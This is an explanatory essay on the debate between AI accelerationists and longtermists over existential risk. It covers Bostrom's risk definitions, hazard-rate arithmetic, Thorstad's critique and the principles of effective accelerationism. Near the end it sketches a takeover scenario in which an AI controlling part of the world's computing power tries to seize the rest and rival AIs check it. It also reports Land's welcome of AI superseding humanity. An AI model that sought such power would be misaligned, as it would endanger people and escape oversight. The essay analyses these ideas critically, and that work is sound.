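# How accelerationists weigh existential risk against the benefits of speed

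## What the dispute is about and who takes part

In the debate over artificial intelligence, accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological progress and that attempts to slow it usually do harm. Critics argue that haste could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many are longtermists, who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority.

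The dispute is over how quickly to develop any sufficiently powerful technology. It might cure diseases, relieve poverty and protect people against other dangers, but it might also cause an irreversible disaster. Waiting may make the disaster less likely, but meanwhile people die of things the technology could have prevented, and older dangers such as nuclear war remain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary that both sides use. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field) to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but refusing the operation means living with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, and die waiting. Bostrom prefers this comparison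 to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because it shows that both going ahead and holding back are risky. The comparison fits individuals better than it fits the species, because everyone now alive has a fatal condition in ageing, and it is much less clear that humanity as a whole has one.

### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept the core of that definition and divided such risks into four classes based on the idea of technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

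- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Both sides can claim the term "existential risk" because Bostrom's classes of it include permanent stagnation. Civilization might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or level off. One of his examples of levelling off is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change and stays in power through surveillance and neurochemical manipulation. In 2002 he imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement in that role. Someone who fears that worldwide controls on AI would permanently halt progress therefore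 fears an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, as does someone who fears a hostile machine.

In 2002 he judged stagnation much less likely than sudden extinction, though he added that a substantial slowdown in development would be a reason to look at it more closely. Stagnation in this sense must be permanent, so a ten-year pause counts only if it leads to a halt that nobody can later lift.

Some readers think the definition covers too much. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and reasoning), proposes separating extinction risks from "stagnation risks". It argues that "existential" suggests only the end of existence, and that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, while the priority of preventing stagnation is more debatable.

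Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it is biologically human. He would not necessarily call it a catastrophe if people changed themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, but permanently preventing all such changes might be one. A rich civilization of machines without consciousness would be a "flawed realization", which is one of his types of existential catastrophe. Some accelerationists accept or even welcome the prospect of machines succeeding humans. By Bostrom's definition, whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what the machines are like, including whether they are conscious.

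The definition does not favour keeping things as they are, either. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be fairly safe on the launch pad or in space but cannot stay where it is. Burning less fuel so as to hover would only postpone the crash. An accelerationist could use the same comparison, but Bostrom draws a more cautious lesson from it. He argues that engineers can work out the best rate at which to burn fuel, whereas nobody knows how to minimize existential risk, and the shortest path to mature technology may not be the best one.

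### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Arguing about speed requires a way to measure danger over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a light bulb with a hazard rate of 1% a month has about a 1% chance of failing in any month that it begins in working order.

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. After five years, the bulb has a cumulative risk of 60 × 0.01 = 0.6. The probability that it has failed is lower than 0.6. The bulb still works only if it has survived every month, so the chances of survival multiply. Over many short intervals, their product comes to e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk and e is about 2.718. The probability of failure is therefore 1 − e^(−X), which is about 45% for this bulb.

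The same arithmetic applies to civilizations. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Bostrom notes that this amounts to 9.5% over a century (1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095). Any constant annual risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, so anyone who hopes for a very long future must hope that the risk falls.

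State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A family in a house with faulty wiring faces a state risk, since each year there adds to the chance of a fire. Transition risk comes from the step to something new, such as the danger of a heart patient's operation. Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. He called the second kind "step risk", and according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord renamed it "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

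These two kinds of risk have different consequences for speed. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If we have no means of deflecting them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. That is a reason to end the exposure soon. A transition risk does not by itself give a reason to hurry, because the size of the danger does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The case for postponing the transition depends on whether it will be safer later.

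The same entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk. It also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because a large share of the dangers are human-made. That inference is loose, since nuclear arsenals are human-made too, yet they threaten the world for as long as states hold them.

Most proposals for delay involve both kinds of risk. Waiting another month exposes the heart patient to another month of disease, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of the operation by more than the disease adds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI, which was a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading guide to the book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers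 see no sign of alien civilizations spreading through space, so some step on the way to becoming such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a takeover by an expansionist AI, because such an AI would spread just as visibly as its makers. The dangers that come before AI may then be larger than Bostrom supposed. The argument relies on a disputed way of reasoning from humanity's own existence, but it gives anyone who accepts it a reason to favour speed out of concern about existential risk.

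### Whose interests count

On a person-affecting view, outcomes are judged only by the interests of people who already exist, while on an impersonal view the interests of people who may come to exist also count. Suppose a treatment would let everyone now alive live for a thousand years, but has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone tomorrow. On a person-affecting view that measures outcomes by expected years of life, the treatment seems worth taking, since it gives each person an expected 900 years, far more than the few decades most people have left. On an impersonal view, the loss also includes every later generation that would never be born, which can make the treatment not worth the risk.

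The choice of view also affects what counts as an existential risk. Bostrom observed in 2002 that many people do not want to die, and that a good future might have to include as many as possible of those now living. By that standard, an eighty-year delay in an otherwise smooth transition to a flourishing advanced civilization would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive at the start would have died before it arrived. He declined to say whether the standard was right.

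Person-affecting views tend to favour speed, because present people will otherwise die within about a century and advanced technology might save them. But *Superintelligence 27* argues that once very long lives become a realistic prospect, present people have much more to lose, so someone who cares only about them should start to fear catastrophe again. Impersonal views tend to favour safety, because so many people might live in the future. Either view can favour the other side, depending on the probabilities.

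### The participants

The word "accelerationism" is older than the quarrel over AI. The critic Benjamin Noys coined it for a strand of radical thought about capitalism, which Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, describes as a cultural movement that embraced technology and abstract thinking as a way through to a postcapitalist future. He sees few of its adherents left. The British philosopher Nick Land took the idea in another direction in the 1990s, when he and his circle at the University of Warwick imagined capitalism driving itself towards machines that would surpass and eliminate humanity. (Violent far-right groups use the same word for their own attempts to bring about social collapse. They play no part in this dispute.)

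Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement started in 2022 by Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and others. Okolo (2025) writes in *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* that its adherents see unrestricted progress in AI as a solution to humanity's problems. They define themselves against "doomers" and "decelerationists". They generally think the danger of extinction from AI is negligible, and trust competition to contain it better than governments would.

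Several technology investors hold similar views without much of the philosophy. The best known is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. The Stanford Review's *Techno optimism with seat belts* calls him the patron saint of e/acc. Another is David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks replied that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, according to Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Sacks and other critics of the proposal also questioned the companies' motives, though investors have a financial stake in the outcome too.

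Growth-minded economists and writers tend to start from the benefits of past growth. The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI-driven prosperity. Leopold Aschenbrenner used a 2020 model to argue that faster growth can improve the long-run chance of survival even if it raises near-term danger. He opposes indefinite moratoriums on AI but, according to The Stanford Review, also wants a crash programme of research into keeping advanced AI under control. Jason Crawford, who runs the Roots of Progress, writes about technology as a source of human welfare.

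Longtermists such as Ord, and Bostrom in much of his work, take the other side. They argue that extinction would be far worse than any delay because the possible future is so large. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that this argument applies a special framework to AI, while other policy questions are analyzed with standard tools. People can also want slower AI without being longtermists. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, the AI researcher David Krueger cites a danger to people alive today, calling for an indefinite international moratorium because the work "could kill us all".

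These camps overlap, and their names are unreliable. Some people who expect AI to turn out well, and who see no reason to treat it differently from other technologies, insist that they are not effective accelerationists. Opponents apply the label more freely. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, applies it to papers by Bostrom and by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Yet Bostrom warned at the start of the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left out the impersonal perspective, and that the best timeline all things considered would also depend on other factors. Amodei was one of the executives who called for a slower pace that September.

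Other positions also combine views from both sides. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports deliberately slowing the most advanced AI in the name of accelerationism, on the theory that slow and smooth development is ultimately fast. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, says that the position of Buterin, a programmer and a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is not solely "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". Some people who worry about AI safety would accept some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

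Four questions distinguish the participants better than their labels do. The first is how likely a catastrophe is. Estimates run from negligible to near certain, and there is no track record of such events to correct them against. The second is whether delay makes catastrophe less likely, which depends on whether anyone uses the time to make AI safer and on what rivals do meanwhile. The third is how much harm delay does. That harm might include deaths from disease, more years of exposure to other dangers, and some chance that a pause leads to permanent stagnation. The fourth is whose lives count. Two people who agree on every probability can still recommend opposite policies if one counts only the living and the other counts everyone who might ever live.

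## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and the longtermist case for safety first

The longtermist case for caution starts from a calculation that seems to favour haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by waiting to settle space. Stars are already giving off energy that could support enormous numbers of people, and that energy is wasted until someone arrives to use it.

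### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it has about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars and, on a cautious estimate, that an average star could sustain 10^10 people, which makes 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, delaying settlement by a century would mean 10^23 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so roughly 3 × 10^13 lives are lost for each second of delay. Bostrom gives the figure as more than ten trillion.

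Bostrom's larger estimate includes people who exist as computer simulations. Computers built around a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and he assumed a human brain needs about 10^17. The computers around each star could then run 10^25 minds, and each second of delay would lose about 10^29 potential lives. He set aside another writer's figure of 10^46 lives a century because it relied on technology that nobody knows how to build.

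Taken alone, these numbers make speed look more important than almost anything else. Bringing settlement forward by a single second would add more than ten trillion lives. To accept this, it is enough to believe that an extra good life is worth the same however many others exist and whenever it is lived. Someone can believe this without being a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Bostrom thought that even these assumptions could be loosened somewhat.

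### Why Bostrom puts safety first

The conclusion reverses if humanity might never settle space. Suppose the resources last for a billion years and people would use them at a steady rate. Each year of delay then loses a billionth of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Reducing the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point therefore saves at least a hundredth of the future, or 10 million years' worth. Bostrom, who noted that galaxies last for billions of years, concluded that one percentage point less risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

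This result depends only on the length of the delay and the length of the future, because the number of lives per second multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe. A ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by as little as one millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians to minimize existential risk and, in effect, to ignore the loss from delay.

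The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

The argument depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom considered what would follow if only present people mattered. Extinction would then cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives, a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. But some of those people might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. Since that reward could be immense, they would have reason to want both safety and speed, and would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. (Bostrom worked out that trade-off in his 2026 paper.)

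### Bringing progress forward

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. He pictures the future as a curve whose height is the value of human life at a given moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A burst of progress that puts civilization one year ahead in every respect shifts the curve one year to the left.

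How much good this does depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's level and gain one at the final level. The gain is approximately

(value per year at the end − value per year now) × years advanced.

But humanity might instead end because of something it invents. Speeding up all progress by a year would then bring that invention a year sooner, and humanity would end a year earlier. The future would lose about one year of life at today's level and gain nothing in return.

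Ord took this up again in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). The timing of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions doesn't depend on human progress, whereas nuclear war and resource exhaustion result from human activity. Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives, but they can't tell from that evidence whether it is also bringing humanity's end closer. Ord did not conclude that faster progress is bad. He left open the possibility, which accelerationists can use in reply, that a civilization that skips a year might also skip that year's danger, which could make the advance worthwhile.

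Reducing risk, by contrast, increases the expected value of the entire future. If the chance of surviving the coming dangers rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of everything afterwards rises by 1.25%. Ord gives the example of a future lasting a million years, a typical lifespan for a species. If humanity spends most of that time at a high level, reaching that level a year sooner is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He considers the improvement in survival much easier to achieve, since advancing all of civilization by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

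A permanent increase in the pace of progress could be worth far more than a one-off advance, at least if the date of humanity's end is fixed, because the effects of the increase grow with the length of the future. Ord doubts that many people have the chance to cause such an increase. Whatever makes faster progress possible would probably be discovered later anyway, so the first discoverer would only have brought it forward.

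### What waiting risks

In his comparison, Bostrom treats delay as a loss of unused resources. For a longtermist, delay does much more harm by keeping humanity exposed to other dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six, including one in ten from AI, one in 1,000 from climate change and one in 10,000 from natural hazards.

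Subtracting one in ten from one in six leaves a risk of nearly 7% from everything except AI, or about 0.07 percentage points a year if spread evenly over a century. If we assume, generously to the accelerationist, that safe superintelligence would immediately remove all of that risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.07 percentage points. That threshold is low, but it is hundreds of thousands of times higher than the one based on wasted starlight.

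Whether a delay lowers existential risk overall depends on how much it reduces the risk from AI, and nobody has a good way to measure that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) supposes that waiting a year lowers the risk from AI by about 1% and adds only 0.0001% from natural hazards. If natural hazards are the only other risk counted, the delay removes far more risk than it adds. But if the 1% means one hundredth of Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI, the delay removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, only slightly more than the 0.07 it adds from all other causes.

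In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) used Bostrom's reasoning against accelerationists who warn that each year of delay puts another galaxy out of humanity's reach. They reply that humanity could lose the whole cosmos through extinction, so even someone who cares only about galaxies should develop AI slowly. This answers the argument about galaxies, but they also want developers to reduce the risk to a negligible level, for example below 0.001% a century. Ord estimates that natural hazards alone pose ten times that risk. If advanced AI could protect people from those hazards and from the much larger man-made dangers, waiting for the last small improvements in AI safety might make extinction more likely.

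### If the danger never passes

The calculations so far assume that if humanity survives the dangers just ahead, it will last for a very long time. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, asks what happens if it does not. He accepts for the sake of argument the high estimates of risk that many longtermists give. Ord's one in six is typical, and participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

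Thorstad takes a figure of 20% and applies it to every century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. If each century it survives has the same value, the expected future is

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 centuries.

Now suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The sum becomes

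1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 centuries.

If existential risk is the same every century, eliminating it for this century adds one century to the expected future, whatever the level of risk. At 0.1% a century, the expected future is 999 centuries, and making this century perfectly safe raises it to 1,000.

Reducing the risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, adds a twentieth of a century, or five years. In Bostrom's calculation the same reduction was worth 10 million years of delay. On Thorstad's numbers a ten-year delay might lose more than it gained, so the losses from waiting can no longer be ignored. Longtermists who call for caution often stress both that the danger is great and that the future could be long, but a long future is very unlikely if the danger is that great in every century.

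Thorstad tests more generous assumptions. Future centuries might be worth more than this one, and if people spread through space in all directions, the volume they occupy could grow with the cube of time. If value grew as fast, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth about 60 times the present century. If the risk were 2% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth over 73,000 times the present century. Growth therefore strengthens the longtermist case, but much more when the risk is low. Without growth in value, even cutting a constant 20% risk by a tenth in every century adds only five-ninths of the present century's value.

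### The time of perils

The longtermist's argument depends on the risk being high now and then falling a long way. This assumption is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that civilizations on many worlds gain the power to destroy themselves, and that each either learns to control it or perishes.

Thorstad models an existential risk of 20% per century during the perilous period and a lower, constant risk afterwards. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like the present one.

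| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Making this century safer is worth a great deal only if the period of high risk ends soon and the risk afterward is very low. If that period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, and slightly reducing the risk today hardly changes that.

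If the later existential risk is constant, humanity's expected future is about one century divided by the risk per century, so lasting Bostrom's billion years, or ten million centuries, requires a risk of about one in ten million per century. Ord estimates that the risk from natural hazards alone is a thousand times higher than that, so humanity would have to protect itself from nature as well as from its own inventions.

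The case for putting safety first can hold even if the future is much shorter than Bostrom assumes. If existential risk fell after this century to one in 10,000 per century, humanity's expected future would be about a million years, and reducing the risk now by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10,000 years. Proposals to slow AI seldom involve delays of more than a few decades.

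There are several reasons to expect such a fall. Bostrom argued in 2013 that, after reaching technological maturity, humanity would have few dangerous technologies left to discover and would have superintelligent advice on avoiding disaster. With settlements in space, no accident on a single planet could kill everyone. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer.

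Thorstad doubts that any of this would be enough. Unity might lead governments to count the whole world's interests instead of their own country's. For a country with 5% of the world's people, that would raise the stakes only twentyfold, far less than the fall in risk requires. India and China each have more than 15%, so their stakes would rise less than sevenfold. Space settlements would protect people from asteroids, which Ord considers a minor risk. They would do less against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach Mars. Settlements in distant star systems might have years of warning, but people will not build them for a very long time.

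Thorstad's criticism sets aside the possibility most important to the dispute over AI, that superintelligence itself might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage other risks. He mentions this in a footnote but says it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. Many longtermists consider AI both the greatest danger ahead and the most likely way out of the perils, so his paper does not refute their main reason for expecting the risk to fall. But if they are right, accelerationists can also argue that every year without superintelligence prolongs the perils.

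### Vast values and small probabilities

The time of perils hypothesis could matter even if it is unlikely to be true, because so much would be at stake if it were. Bostrom's 2013 paper applies this kind of reasoning to a tiny reduction in risk. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10^16 future lives of about a century each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

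Bostrom estimated 10^52 lives when he included simulated minds. He wrote that even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. (Multiplying his figures gives 10^30.) He said one might conclude that the smallest reduction in existential risk was worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

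Many philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable, and call a theory that leads to it fanatical. Under such a theory, a large enough imagined reward would outweigh any real benefit, however weak the evidence for the reward. The theory would also make it hard to choose between policies. For example, a pause in AI development might slightly reduce the chance of extinction and slightly raise the chance of permanent stagnation. If a difference of one in a billion can decide the matter, nobody can estimate the two effects precisely enough to tell which is larger.

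Another problem with Bostrom's tiny percentages is the period they cover. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that correcting common errors in such calculations greatly lowers the value of reducing risk. One error is confusing the risk in a single century with the risk over the whole future. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity must keep its risk below about two in a million in every century. Raising the chance of surviving that long from zero to one in a hundred million would therefore be an extraordinary achievement, even though the change sounds tiny.

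Longtermists reply that their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will last a billion years or that it will not. A government deciding whether to slow a whole industry might also change the risk by whole percentage points, even though a single donor or researcher could not.

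The response also questions the estimates of constant risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected future of 1,000 years, while 0.01% gives 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.02% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes the expected future longer than the average risk would suggest.

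The same method shows that even a small credence in the time of perils can greatly raise the value of removing this century's risk. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will be 20% in every century, and gives a 1% chance that it will fall sharply after this one. If it would fall to 0.1% per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth about three centuries, compared with one in Thorstad's original model. If it would fall to one in ten million, removing this century's risk is worth about 20,000 centuries, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance. A longtermist can reasonably say that 1% is not a tiny probability, but needs some evidence that such a large and lasting fall is that likely.

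## The founding texts of effective accelerationism

The founders of effective accelerationism agree with longtermists that the future could be enormous, but disagree about what threatens it. They argue that intelligence naturally spreads, that free competition helps it spread, and that people who try to hold it back are the main danger. They take most of their argument from physics and biology, and one of its central ideas from the philosopher Nick Land.

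### What e/acc took from Nick Land

Land thinks of capitalism as a runaway process. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he says it runs on positive feedback. Commerce stimulates industry, industry stimulates commerce, and each round is larger than the last. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to keep a room at a steady temperature, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. Land thinks capitalism has no goal except growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

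Land had been developing this view since the early 1990s. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker profile, quotes Land's 1993 description of capitalism as "an invasion from the future". In his account, the invader was an artificial intelligence assembling itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In 1994 he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

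Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who writes that Land finds this prospect joyous and has no interest in preserving any human population. At a recent party in San Francisco, the musician Grimes asked Land whether people could direct AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

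*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's concept of capital, finds contradictions in his work that cast doubt on whether capital can break away from human beings as he describes. Companies still make money mostly by selling things that people want. Land's account requires machines to become customers and owners as well as tools, which is possible but does not follow from capitalism reinforcing itself.

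Verdon, the co-founder of e/acc, credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but he does not share Land's indifference to what survives. Verdon wants consciousness and civilization to spread through the universe and thinks people can help, whereas Land believes events are already moving too fast for people to decide much about them. Lê complains in *The No-Human Future* that accelerationists who expect technology to bring something close to paradise misunderstand accelerationism. That may be a fair reading of Land, but it does not count against e/acc, whose founders were free to keep one of his ideas and drop the rest.

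### The argument from physics

In July 2022 Verdon, under the pen name Beff, set out the reasoning behind the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Its short points form an argument with roughly five steps.

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Life began this way.
2. Intelligence is a faster version of the same process, because it helps living things to find resources.
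3. States and companies are larger organisms made of many people. Capitalism moves resources to the ones most useful to civilization, so it too is a form of intelligence.
4. A system like this adapts faster when it contains more variety. Governments reduce the variety, and they cannot understand the system well enough to steer it.
5. People should therefore help the process along. Trying to hold civilization in its present state would end in catastrophe.

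The first step relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. England built on a result by Gavin Crooks, who compared the probability of a microscopic change with the probability of the same change running backwards. If the change releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT),

where k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A change that releases ten times kT is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. England used this to explain how matter under a strong outside drive, such as sunlight, can drift into arrangements that absorb energy well. Each rearrangement that absorbs a lot of energy and gives it off as heat is hard to undo.

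Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and converts more of it to entropy. Crooks's formula does not show this, because it compares a change with its own reversal, not one future with another. England's work does allow a comparison between different outcomes, but the result depends on the energy stored in each outcome and how easily matter can reach it, as well as on the heat released. Petrol, for example, would release a great deal of heat if it burned, but it can sit in a garage for years without igniting.

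Turning energy into heat does not require life, either. The lifeless Moon absorbs nearly 90% of the sunlight that reaches it and re-emits it as heat, while the Earth absorbs only about 70%. England's results may help explain how life could begin, but they do not predict that life will become intelligent or build a market economy.

Even if the prediction were right, that would not mean people should want it to come true. Verdon writes that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", meaning this supposed bias towards larger and smarter civilizations. One reader of Beff's post replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer, explaining that the universe wants her body to decompose so that its nitrogen and phosphorus can feed younger living things. The doctor is right that decomposition would release these nutrients, but that is not a reason to let her die.

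Verdon could make a better argument by using physics only to explain how to achieve a goal justified on other grounds. He writes that life and intelligence are a "very special state of matter" and that maintaining them will require energy from beyond the solar system. Someone who already values intelligence can take this as advice on how to preserve it. But Bostrom and most longtermists share that goal, so the dispute is then about whether speed serves it. Intelligence would also hardly need a movement to help it if the universe favoured it so strongly. If regulators can stop the process, it might also fail in other ways, including through an accident with AI.

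### Variety and control

Verdon bases his case for free markets on a theorem about natural selection by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Verdon's wording, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals' fitness differs.

Suppose half the capital in an economy belongs to firms growing by 1% a year and half to firms growing by 3%. Average growth starts at 2%, but the faster firms gradually make up more of the economy, which raises the average by about 0.01 percentage points in the first year. If the rates were 0% and 4%, average growth would still start at 2%, but it would rise four times as fast.

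The theorem covers less than Verdon needs. It describes only the change that selection causes in otherwise fixed conditions, and Fisher recognized that a worsening environment can cancel the gain. Selection also uses up variety as the winners take over, so a market can end in monopoly even without regulation. And fitness means success at multiplying, whether or not that benefits anyone, so the theorem applies as well to strains of influenza as to companies.

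Competition between firms is useful partly because most failures are small. A restaurant that serves bad food closes, its customers eat elsewhere, and other restaurants learn from it. Selection cannot work like this when one failure destroys the whole population, and each additional laboratory would add risk as well as variety. If a hundred laboratories each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 10% a year and about 63% over ten years.

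An accelerationist can reply that a single authority would be no safer. Verdon warns that top-down control fails when the people at the top are corrupt, and that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy. In the example, replacing the hundred laboratories with one world project would reduce the risk only if that project had a hazard rate below 10% a year. That standard does not seem hard for a careful project to meet, but one with reckless or tyrannical leaders might not meet it. Verdon's warning is a good reason to worry about who controls AI, but a weaker reason to reject safety rules for many competing developers, which do not require a single project.

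Verdon also argues that controlling a civilization is practically impossible. It is a chaotic system, so small differences can have large and unpredictable effects. Regulators see only part of it and use simple models to understand it. Even complete surveillance would not help, he says, because no model that people can understand would be good enough.

This would be a serious objection to planning a whole economy, but most safety rules are far less ambitious. A simple device called a governor keeps a steam engine from running too fast, though nobody can predict the motion of every molecule inside it, and cities build flood walls even though the weather is chaotic. If civilization is too complicated for regulators to understand, then nobody can know that it will be safe without them. Verdon writes that e/acc is about "having faith" in the process of adaptation. He could say that markets do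 not need a forecast because people correct mistakes as they appear, which is often true but assumes that someone survives the mistake.

The last step, that a static civilization would fail catastrophically, is the easiest to accept. A society that never changed would eventually meet a threat it could not handle, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But few people who want slower AI want everything else to stop. Verdon expects an adaptive system to overtake a static one only on "sufficiently long timescales", which leaves open whether a ten-year delay would do any harm.

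Verdon's own goal for e/acc suggests that a short delay would do little harm. He describes that goal as climbing the "Kardashev gradient", after a scale that ranks civilizations by their energy use. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and a civilization at the scale's second level would use the whole output of its star, which for the sun is about 4 × 10^26 watts. If energy use grew by 3% a year, reaching that level would take about a thousand years. A ten-year halt in growth would add about 1% to that time, while extinction would make the goal impossible. Permanently slowing growth to 2% a year would add about 500 years, which explains why accelerationists worry more about lasting controls than about short delays.

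### Competition as protection

In the 2022 notes, competition is mainly a way to find and use resources. Many supporters of e/acc also consider it the best protection against dangerous AI. Gil Mark, who leads generative AI products at LinkedIn, defended a version of this view in Podcast Addict's *Does AI Competition = AI Alignment?* (2025). He thinks superintelligent AIs are much easier to align with the goals people intend if people build several at once and let them compete. Someone who accepts this argument would estimate a lower existential risk for a world with many powerful AIs than for a world with one.

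The reasoning resembles the balance of power between countries. If an AI that controls 5% of the world's computing power tried to seize the rest, the AIs that control the other 95% would have a reason to stop it, since they would lose what they have. An AI that expects the others to stop it may therefore not try.

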